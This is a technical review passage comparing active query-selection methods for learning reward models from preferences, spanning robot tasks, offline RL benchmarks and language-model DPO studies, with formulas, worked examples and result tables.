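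In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) test information gain in unfamiliar environments and find that it does well. Their example is Alice, who designs a reward function for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, penalising layovers is enough to make the program buy her favourite flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot the overnight penalty. The next time, it buys a cheap overnight flight. The remedy is to ask her to compare two reward functions that ignore layovers. One would choose a cheap overnight flight and the other a more expensive daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

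In a flight-buying task and a navigation task, each with 20 features, simulated users answered 20 such queries in one environment, and the experimenters measured regret in 100 new ones. Queries selected by information gain led to substantially lower regret than random queries. The difference grew over the session, probably because a random query seldom addresses the little uncertainty that is left. All the features could matter in the new environments, so ignoring any of them had less benefit. Low uncertainty did not guarantee good behaviour. When the learner wrongly assumed a linear reward, its uncertainty became very low but its regret stayed high.

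Information gain can only select queries that the available trajectories allow, so the queries may not cover preferences that matter where the robot will work. If the car learns in a simulator without trams, no query can show whether the passenger minds tram tracks. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method.

For rewards with few parameters, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) still describes information gain as the state of the art, citing Ellis and colleagues among others. But a designer with a rough idea of where the robot will go can include several places in the similarity measure, which uses that idea without relying on it completely. Suppose the passenger takes 80% of trips in the town and 20% in the city, and $f$ is the proportion of trips on which two reward functions produce the same driving.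 The query about speed then raises the expected similarity from 0.45 to 0.74, and the query about the tracks raises it only to 0.49, so the car asks about speed first. A second question would raise the expected similarity to 0.804 if it were about the tracks and 0.801 if it were about speed again, so the car now asks about the tracks. It would never have done so with a measure based on the town alone.

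## Benchmarks with neural-network reward models

Nearly all the rewards described so far are weighted sums of features chosen beforehand. A neural network can instead compute a reward from a robot's raw state, such as its joint angles and velocities, so designers don't have to think of every relevant feature. The extra flexibility can be necessary. In simulations by Park and Collins, a linear reward model's error on held-out pairs levelled off above 10%, while a Gaussian process kept improving.

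Computing information gain requires samples from the belief over the reward model's parameters, which are hard to draw when the model is a neural network. A small network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. Even a Gaussian belief over them would need a covariance matrix with 29 million entries, and the true belief is usually not Gaussian. It can have many separate peaks, because very different parameter settings can fit the same answers.

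### Substitutes for the belief

The most common substitute is an ensemble, the same group of separately trained networks used to measure disagreement. Each network counts as one sample from the belief. Every extra sample requires training another network, so ensembles usually have only three to seven members.

Dropout gets its samples from a single network. It switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step and continues to do so during prediction, where each random pattern of missing units counts as a sample.

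The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. The program measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their trained values, then centers a Gaussian on those values, making it narrower in directions where the fit worsens faster. It can draw any number of samples from this Gaussian, but they all come from around one peak. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses this approximation to estimate the uncertainty in a network's prediction of which of two options would win. Its selection rule divides the queries between strong candidates and uncertain comparisons.

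Last-layer sampling reduces the problem to the linear one in the earlier sections. The hidden layers of the small network above turn a state into 64 numerical features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. The program trains the whole network, freezes the hidden layers and runs a Markov chain sampler over the last layer's 65 parameters. The samples then represent uncertainty about how much each learned feature matters, but not about whether the network has learned the right features.

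### How a poor belief distorts the score

Query B from the earlier table had an information gain of 0.714 bits because the hurried and cautious passengers would usually answer it in opposite ways. Suppose the answers so far fit both passengers equally well, but all five networks in an ensemble have converged on the hurried one. Each network predicts a 95% chance that the passenger will choose the first trajectory. Because the networks agree, the estimated information gain is zero, and the program never selects the query that would correct them.

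The opposite error wastes questions. Suppose the answers have already established that the passenger is hurried, but half the dropout patterns remove units that the prediction depends on, so those samples predict 50%. The program then scores query B at 0.21 bits, although the answer would add no information. More answers may not fix this, because how much the samples vary depends partly on the dropout rate the designer chose.

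Small ensembles also make the estimate coarse. For a query whose true information gain is one bit, an estimate from five independent samples is 0.17 bits too low on average. The error varies between queries, so a program that picks the highest score out of thousands will tend to pick queries whose scores are too high.

### Disagreement against random queries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward network and a policy at the same time. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. The program drew ten times as many random pairs as it would show, then showed people those on which three reward networks disagreed most.

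To test selection by disagreement, the researchers compared it with random selection, using 700 simulated answers per run on robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari games. The results were mixed, and on some tasks selecting by disagreement made performance worse. They called their uncertainty estimate "a crude approximation" and suggested ideally choosing queries by the expected value of their information.

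In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tried several ways to improve active query selection on CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Information gain worked better when the program chose one query at a time instead of ten, and retraining the reward network from scratch after new answers helped both active and random selection. Even with both changes, none of the four acquisition functions (rules for scoring queries) was significantly better than random selection.

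Clarke then filled half the pool with copies of a single pair. Random selection needed many more answers, while information gain was hardly affected, so the uncertainty estimates were at least good enough for it to avoid redundant questions. Clarke attributed the earlier result to CartPole being too easy. About 30 answers were enough to solve it, and a network's uncertainty estimates may still be poor after so few.

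Clarke also suspected that ten candidates per query might be too few when informative behaviour is rare. If one pair in 1,000 is informative, a pool of 50 has a 5% chance of containing one.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, gave a more favourable result. Over ten runs on a task with a four-legged robot, selecting queries by ensemble disagreement or answer entropy led to better policies than random selection, but choosing queries to cover the range of behaviour did not. The uncertainty-based methods had this advantage even though more of their queries compared equally good clips. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) cites this comparison as its reason for using disagreement throughout.

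*LEMUR* (2026) found that an entropy rule with ten candidates for every query gave only a modest gain over random selection. How much behaviour each clip covered mattered significantly more than which clips the program chose. Christiano and colleagues had also found that people's comparisons of longer clips were more useful per clip, though less useful per frame.

### Learning from stored behaviour

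A robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself or its surroundings. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoid this by using only recorded behaviour. Their program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, learns a reward from the preferences between them, labels every recorded step with that reward and trains a policy on the labelled data.

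They began by checking whether the reward matters at all in D4RL, a popular collection of such datasets. They replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average and trained policies as usual. On a dataset of expert running by a simulated cheetah, the policy scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with the constant one. Their training method, advantage-weighted regression, imitates each recorded action with a weight of

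$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V$ is the total expected from that state, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the difference counts. If all the rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and the policy simply copies the data. With expert data, that is enough.

Shin and colleagues therefore focused on five tasks where an uninformative reward clearly hurt performance. The table shows policy scores averaged over three runs and scaled so that random actions score 0 and the true reward gives 100. Each ensemble had seven networks, and a perfectly consistent simulated user answered the queries.

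| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Cheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

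Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. According to the paper's discussion, it did so on all five, but random selection was clearly better on merging traffic. Information gain beat random selection on three tasks when it used an ensemble and on none when it used dropout. The information gain formula was the same in both cases, so the quality of the belief about the reward seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score for selecting queries.

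The ranking also depended on how the policy was trained. When Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, which gives low value estimates to actions missing from the data, disagreement fell below random selection on both mazes. On the medium maze, disagreement scored 33.1 and random selection 41.1, while information gain with an ensemble scored 115.4. Each result comes from three runs, so some of these reversals may be chance, but they make it hard to name a best acquisition function from this study.

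Six people also took part in a pilot on the medium maze. Retraining an ensemble between questions was too slow, so each person answered 100 random queries in advance and each method then chose 15 of those answers to learn from. The average raw scores were 119.8 for random selection, 117.3 for ensemble disagreement and 116.8 for information gain with an ensemble, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the researchers combined all 600 answers into one pool, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement scored 122.6. They attribute the lack of benefit from active selection to the small pools. This is plausible because a method that must take 15 of 100 random pairs cannot be very selective.

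### A Kalman filter over 200 directions

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (September 2026) try to maintain a probability distribution over a network's parameters that takes little compute to update and is easy to sample. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on evidence that a network can often learn a task by changing its parameters in relatively few directions.

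The program first trains the network briefly on eight answered queries and saves 200 snapshots of the parameters along the way. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the snapshots vary. Stacking 200 such directions in a matrix $A$ gives

$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

where $\theta$ is the full set of parameters, $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, and the 200 numbers in $z$ are the only unknowns. The belief about $z$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which now has 40,000 entries instead of millions.

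An extended Kalman filter updates this belief after each answer. Kalman filters usually track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the hidden state is $z$ and the measurement is the person's answer $y$, which is 1 if they pick trajectory A and 0 otherwise. The filter predicts the answer with the Bradley-Terry formula, calculates how far off the prediction was, and corrects the mean in proportion:

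$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^{\top} \Sigma h + v}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K\,(y - \hat y), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - K h^{\top} \Sigma$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of A, $h$ is the rate at which that probability changes with each entry of $z$, and $v$ is the assumed noise variance. If there is a single unknown, with the paper's values $\Sigma = 0.07$ and $v = 0.07$, and we assume $h = 1$, the gain $K$ is 0.5. If the filter predicted A with probability 0.6 and the person picks A, the estimate rises by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and its variance halves to 0.035.

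The filter updates using only the newest answer, whereas the other methods retrain on all answers so far. To choose the next query, the program draws 100 values of $z$, turns each into a complete network and applies the usual information-gain estimator.

The filter gains this speed by using a rough noise model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the variance of an answer is $\hat y(1 - \hat y)$, which is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either option. The filter assumes 0.07 throughout, so it gives too much weight to answers about nearly equal options. Zhou and Bıyık report that performance is sensitive to all the noise settings, which a designer would have to tune before anyone teaches the robot.

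### Five beliefs, with and without active selection

Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. They tested each method both with queries chosen by information gain and with queries drawn at random. The 12 D4RL tasks included running robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the eight starting answers, each learner received 60 more from a simulated user who was wrong about 5–15% of the time. The queries came from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step clips, and the researchers tested the learned rewards on another 3,000 pairs.

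The researchers measured held-out log-likelihood after every answer and summarised each run by the normalised area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the learned reward fits well early in the session. The table shows how much active selection increased this area for each method, and how much larger the area was for active PreferenceEKF than for the other active methods. The p-values come from one-sided tests over 12 seeds.

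| Method | Active minus random | p | PreferenceEKF's lead | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.064 |

According to the main text, information gain was the only score for which active selection did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. This is accurate if "at least as well" means that no method did significantly worse. The authors also claim in the appendix that every active version outperformed its random counterpart, but their significance tests support this only for the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. They acknowledge there that active PreferenceEKF did only about as well as its random version.

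Judging by the table, someone using an ensemble would gain more from changing the method than from choosing the queries. Active selection raised the ensemble's area by 0.12, while switching to PreferenceEKF with random queries would have raised it by about 0.16. PreferenceEKF had some of that lead before the first of the 60 queries, probably because it had overfitted the eight starting answers less. Active selection may also have less to improve when a method already fits well from a few random answers, much as Clarke suspected of CartPole. None of these areas translates directly into a number of answers saved.

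When queries were scored by disagreement or answer entropy, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling still fitted best overall, but neither gained from active selection. Much of PreferenceEKF's shortfall with disagreement came from very poor results on two tasks, one with the pen and one with a large maze.

In a smaller experiment with three seeds, the final log-likelihood with five samples was −0.22 for PreferenceEKF, −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout. Giving both options equal probability scores −0.69, so dropout's predictions were worse than guessing. An ensemble of 100 networks reached −0.31, which suggests that five networks are too few to represent the belief well.

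PreferenceEKF was also much faster. An active run took 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling, the method closest to it in accuracy. Choosing the queries took only about two of the 12 minutes, or roughly two seconds per query, so a person answering them would hardly notice the wait.

The advantage of active selection disappeared when Zhou and Bıyık used human answers that other researchers had crowdsourced. No method fitted these answers well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Bıyık suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. This probably explains part of the result, but people may also make different kinds of errors from the simulated user, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. On three tasks with camera images, active PreferenceEKF improved on random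 selection overall, although the results varied by task.

Finally, the researchers trained policies on the rewards each method had learned. Although these rewards differed markedly in fit, the policies performed about equally well. They matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse.

### Why a better fit need not give a better policy

The datasets may be part of the explanation. Shin and colleagues showed that a constant reward is often good enough on D4RL, and several of Zhou and Bıyık's tasks use the same families of running robots. If a policy mostly imitates its data, improving the reward cannot help it much.

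But more accurate preference predictions also did not lead to better policies on some tasks that Shin and colleagues had chosen because the reward matters. After ten rounds of queries on merging traffic, information gain with dropout predicted 89.3% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 84.1% for random selection, yet its policy scored 84.2 and random selection's scored 110.1. On the medium maze, information gain with an ensemble raised the accuracy from 68.6% to 82.4% but left the policy score almost unchanged. Held-out accuracy counts every test pair equally, while a policy depends mainly on how the reward ranks the few behaviours it might adopt.

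In a system that learns by trial and error, the agent's behaviour changes as its policy improves. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this for a simulated agent crossing a square to reach a goal. Random selection and selection by disagreement both often picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Answers about those clips could improve the reward model overall but did little to help the agent learn what it was trying to learn at the time.

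To fix this, they draw queries only from the agent's recent behaviour, which made it learn much faster. On several movement tasks, performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history. This agrees with Lindner and colleagues' corridor experiments, where selecting by information gain used queries on stretches of corridor that the policies never reached. As with other scores tied to one setting, the learned reward may be unreliable in other settings.

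When Christiano and colleagues made queries only at the start of training, the answers didn't cover the policy's later behavior. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Training on an inaccurate reward can even work better than training on the true one. With 1,400 simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The researchers attribute this to the learned reward also giving credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes the task easier to learn. The kitchen score of 158.8 in the table from Shin and colleagues may have a similar cause. A test of reward accuracy would count such helpful differences as errors.

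### What simulated answers can test

Simulated teachers let researchers repeat the same session with different acquisition functions and many random seeds, and add one kind of error at a time. The teachers in *B-Pref* include one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that puts too much weight on the end of a clip. Wrong answers often led to poor policies, which a benchmark with only a perfect teacher would not have shown.

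A perfect teacher detects even the smallest difference in reward, so a rule that favours near-ties is not penalised for selecting questions that people would find hard. People also judge by standards other than the benchmark's reward. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot. There they were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

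Reducing the number of answers may also save little money when each one is quick. People took three to five seconds per comparison in the 2017 experiments. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. An acquisition function that halved the number of answers would have saved about $18, less than the cost of another training run.

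## Trials on language-model preference data

Comparing two short clips of a robot takes a few seconds, while comparing two summaries means reading both and the original text. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) allow five minutes per comparison. At that rate, one person would need about four years of full-time work to answer 100,000 queries, so even a modest reduction in the number of queries is valuable.

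In these trials, a query consists of a prompt, such as a user's question, and two text responses to it. The pool of pairs usually exists before anybody answers a query, so programs select pairs instead of synthesising them. The reward model starts with strong prior knowledge because designers build it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. To avoid the cost of human labels, researchers often have another model answer the queries. Many trials select queries by something other than information gain over reward parameters, so their success or failure may reflect the particular selection rule more than active selection in general.

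### Information gain and repeated prompts

Gleave and Irving tested active selection on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They built an ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained model, each with its own randomly initialised final layer. For each of 4,096 labels, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to be labelled. They tried choosing by answer entropy, by disagreement and by Thompson sampling, which picks a random member of the ensemble and uses its reward estimates. None of these methods was significantly better than random selection.

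To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and had it generate the answers, so they knew the true probability of each answer. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its error. They suspect that copies of one pre-trained model remain too similar for their disagreement to be a good guide to their error. They also warn that a fixed pool of pairs may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly written pairs could be more informative.

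In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same human labels and scored queries by information gain itself. They trained an ensemble of small networks on features from a 7-billion-parameter language model, which they left unchanged. Selecting queries by information gain alone was again no better than random selection on the Reddit data.

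One reason was repetition. The program chose 320 comparisons at a time without updating its belief in between. The pool held about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so one puzzling post could supply several of the highest-scoring comparisons. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. The driving simulations had the same problem with batches, and the remedy is also similar. The method of Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM, adds a term for diversity:

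$$\text{score}(Q) = I(\theta; q \mid Q) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{\psi\bigl(n(x) + 1\bigr)}{d}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters and $x$ is the prompt. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the language model's feature space, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts already chosen within that neighbourhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The researchers set $k = 13$, $d = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

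With these settings, choosing a comparison lowers the score of the other comparisons for the same prompt by 0.01 the first time, 0.005 the second and 0.0033 the third. Suppose two comparisons for one post have information gains of 0.050 and 0.048, and a comparison for an unrelated but equally unusual post has 0.042. The program picks the first, which lowers the second to 0.038, and then picks the one for the unrelated post.

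BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on the Reddit data, as measured by held-out log-likelihood. It needed 68% fewer on a test set of news summaries, which were absent from its training data. Plain information gain also beat random selection on the news test, though BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated. These savings are in learning a reward model, and Melo and colleagues did not use that model to fine-tune a language model.

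They also tried replacing information gain with answer entropy while keeping the diversity term, and the results were much worse. People labelling language-model preference data typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. If two people agree 70% of the time and err independently at the same rate on every pair, each gives the majority's answer 82% of the time, and a label carries at most 0.31 bits. But the noise varies greatly between pairs, as Gleave and Irving point out, and answer entropy favours the noisiest pairs, where another label adds the least information.

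### Learning only which response is better

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, add a simple greedy rule to the experimental design described earlier. It has the same goal, to predict the better response in each pair. If $z$ is the difference in features between the two responses, $\hat\theta$ the estimated weights and $u(z)$ the half-width of the confidence interval for the reward difference, the program picks the pair with the largest

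$$u(z) - \lvert \hat\theta^{\top} z \rvert$$

The interval would have to shrink by this much to exclude zero. A small example shows how the rule differs from the alternatives.

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Half-width of interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A rule that selects the widest interval picks pair 1, even though its interval of 0.5 to 3.5 already makes the better response clear. Answer entropy picks pair 3 because its estimated difference is smallest, although that estimate is already precise. The greedy rule picks pair 2.

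The greedy rule's advantage can be large in theory. Zhao and Jun describe a problem with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward difference $\varepsilon$ and the others have a difference of 1. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the widest-interval rule needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels because it spreads them almost evenly, while the greedy rule needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

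A test on real data used Anthropic HH, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses. The reward was a linear function of features from an unchanged Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and it was trained in batches of 50 labels. The five baselines were random selection, answer entropy, the widest interval, D-optimal design and selective sampling, which goes through a shuffled list and takes the first pair whose interval extends below a threshold. D-optimal design shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights, which is close to maximising information gain when the belief about the weights is roughly Gaussian.

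Across 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than all five alternatives. Answer entropy eventually came close to it after a slow start. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly.

Zhao and Jun also used each learned reward to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. On average, the greedy rule beat every baseline at all three labelling budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was fairly small and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Uncertainty is also much easier to calculate for a linear reward than for Gleave and Irving's ensemble.

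### Labelling steps in a proof or calculation

Active selection has also reduced the number of labels needed to train process reward models, which check a mathematical solution step by step to find the first error. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to label the steps. Each label marks a step as correct or incorrect, so these are not preference queries.

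The reward model has many output heads on one shared network. The program requests labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence is below 95% or the standard deviation of their predictions exceeds 0.005. The rule therefore combines versions of answer entropy and disagreement. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, with half the labels, it matched the accuracy of training on all of them and beat random selection of the same number of labels by 3.3%.

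The random baseline may understate how well random selection works. Duan and colleagues took it from intermediate points of a run on the full, shuffled dataset, and a run planned for half the data might have done better. They later made a more direct comparison by training the same starting model twice, once on 256,000 solutions from the set their rule had kept and once on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The selected data again gave better results.

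Low confidence was a useful signal here, and combining it with disagreement worked better than using either alone. On the summaries, replacing information gain with answer entropy had made results worse. The difference probably comes from the labels. A step in a calculation is usually right or wrong, so a capable labeller can resolve the model's uncertainty, but two readers may prefer different summaries.

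### When the answers train the language model directly

A reward model is normally an intermediate product. Designers use it to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, much as a robot plans with its learned reward. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, omits this stage and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats the model's own probabilities as an implicit reward,

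$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training. (A further term, the same for every response to a prompt, cancels in comparisons.) Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. In online DPO, the current model also writes new responses for each round of comparisons.

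Oh, Lee and colleagues (April 2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random selection with an entropy-then-margin rule for online DPO. The program first estimates how varied the language model's responses to each prompt are,

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi\bigl(y^{(m)} \mid x\bigr)$$

and keeps the prompts with the highest values. From those it takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Neither step measures information gain about reward parameters. A request for a poem, for instance, can have a high entropy simply because there are many ways to write one.

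The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Reward models and GPT-5 models judged the responses. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, random selection had the higher win rate with all three GPT-5 judges, by 54.7% to 49.0%, 58.1% to 51.6% and 53.4% to 49.1%. Two of the win rates for active selection were below 50%, which means the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds compared with 9.

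The entropy-then-margin rule did seem to prevent some collapses, in which a model loses much of its general ability. On the harmlessness task with one of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random selection, but nothing with active selection. That 9.6-point average comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 15.9, which would fit one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. The rule did not prevent losses reliably. On the instruction-following task, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points with both methods under one judge. Under another judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random selection.

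The collapses also show that win rates can be misleading. In one example, Gemma-2B gave only empty responses by the end of training, yet its win rate exceeded 70%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the choice of rule matters a good deal. It also tested the entropy-then-margin approach, which did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. The researchers suggest that pairs with a large difference in implicit reward are useful early, when the model may be confidently wrong about which response is better, but that later the model already ranks most such pairs correctly, so labelling them adds little.

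Their own method, ActiveDPO, measures how much a comparison differs from those already labelled. It picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla r(x, y_1) - \nabla r(x, y_2)$$

where the gradient $\nabla r$ describes how the implicit reward changes with the language model's parameters, and $V$ adds up $g g^{\top}$ over the pairs chosen so far. It resembles the widest-interval rule, with gradients in place of fixed features. If earlier pairs have already covered a direction, $V^{-1}$ is small there and similar pairs score low. The program updates $V$ after every choice within a batch, which discourages repetition. It also compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and scales it to unit length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and would otherwise be neglected.

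In each round, the program chose 50 of 3,000 new pairs. ActiveDPO produced higher-scoring responses than random selection and two other active rules on summaries and long answers, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But the reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the final responses, so the test mainly measures how quickly a language model learns to produce responses that this reward model scores highly. One comparison was also uneven, because the random baseline got new responses from the updated model and the widest-interval baseline did not. Lin and colleagues expect active methods to differ less on very noisy data and on larger models.

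### Why an uncertain pair can be a poor training example

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, March 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a query can be informative about a reward and still make poor training data. The researchers collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models. A selection rule then chose one pair of responses per prompt for a large language model to judge. The researchers used each resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

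Three of the rules come from dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly compares two options, usually to find the best one. Two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select for a clear gap in quality. The table shows gains in average benchmark score over the starting model.

| Rule | Pair it looks for | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
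| InfoMax | Most uncertainty about which is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably strong response and its closest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | One probably very good, one probably very poor | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small model's response, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

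After fine-tuning, all three dueling-bandit rules performed worse than random selection. InfoMax, the rule that focuses most on uncertainty, still produced a reward model at least as good as random selection's. Its lead of 0.019 was just under the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant.

The DPO formula helps to explain the difference. At the start of training, the implicit rewards of both responses are zero, so each label pushes the model towards the chosen response with a strength of one half. If the judge would pick response A with probability $p$, the average push towards A is

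$$\tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p) = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the reward model has no uncertainty left about one pair: the judge would prefer the good response to the bad one 98% of the time. Asking about this pair gives no information about the reward, but the average push on the language model is 0.48. In a second pair, both responses are good, and under the reward model it is equally likely that the judge would pick the first 70% or 30% of the time. The answer is worth 0.119 bits, as for query C in the driving example, but the average push is only 0.2 in either direction, and it makes one good response less likely. Information gain therefore selects the second pair, although the language model learns less from it.

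A robot that learns a reward and then plans with it avoids most of this conflict, because a planner doesn't imitate the options in the queries. With DPO, every query is also a training example. The reward model may give a bad response a low score long before the language model has learned to avoid it.

DeltaQwen relies on contrast alone. It always pairs responses from a large and a small model of the same family and treats the large model's as better, so it needs no labels. It had the highest fine-tuning score but produced by far the worst reward model. It also lost much of its advantage under two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did relatively well under both alternatives when the dataset was large.

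Melikidze and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either new rule gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. This is a large reduction in labels, but AlpacaEval 2, one of the four benchmarks, accounts for over half of DRTS's lead over random selection in the table. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score of those trained on the full dataset made without active selection. The reduction in labels also doesn't account for the computation needed to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

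### When random selection is enough

The studies differ in so many ways that their results need not contradict each other.

| Study | Selection rule | Who labels | What the labels train | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Answer entropy, disagreement, Thompson sampling | People | Reward model | No better |
| Melo and colleagues | Information gain plus diversity | People | Reward model | 33–68% fewer labels |
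| Zhao and Jun | Interval width minus estimated difference | People | Linear reward | More accurate |
| Duan and colleagues | Low confidence or disagreement | A model | Process reward model | Better with the same labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Response entropy, then reward margin | Models | Language model | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | Gradient-based uncertainty | A model | Language model | Higher reward |
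| Melikidze and colleagues | Clear quality gap | A model | Both | Better for both |

Oh and colleagues attribute their result mainly to strong starting models, which need so little adjustment that almost any comparison works. This may be part of the explanation, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. Melo and colleagues varied the size of the language model that supplied the features, and BAL-PM saved 31–33% of the labels at 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the saving for a reward model. For fine-tuning, the question remains open because none of these studies fine-tuned a language model above 8 billion parameters.

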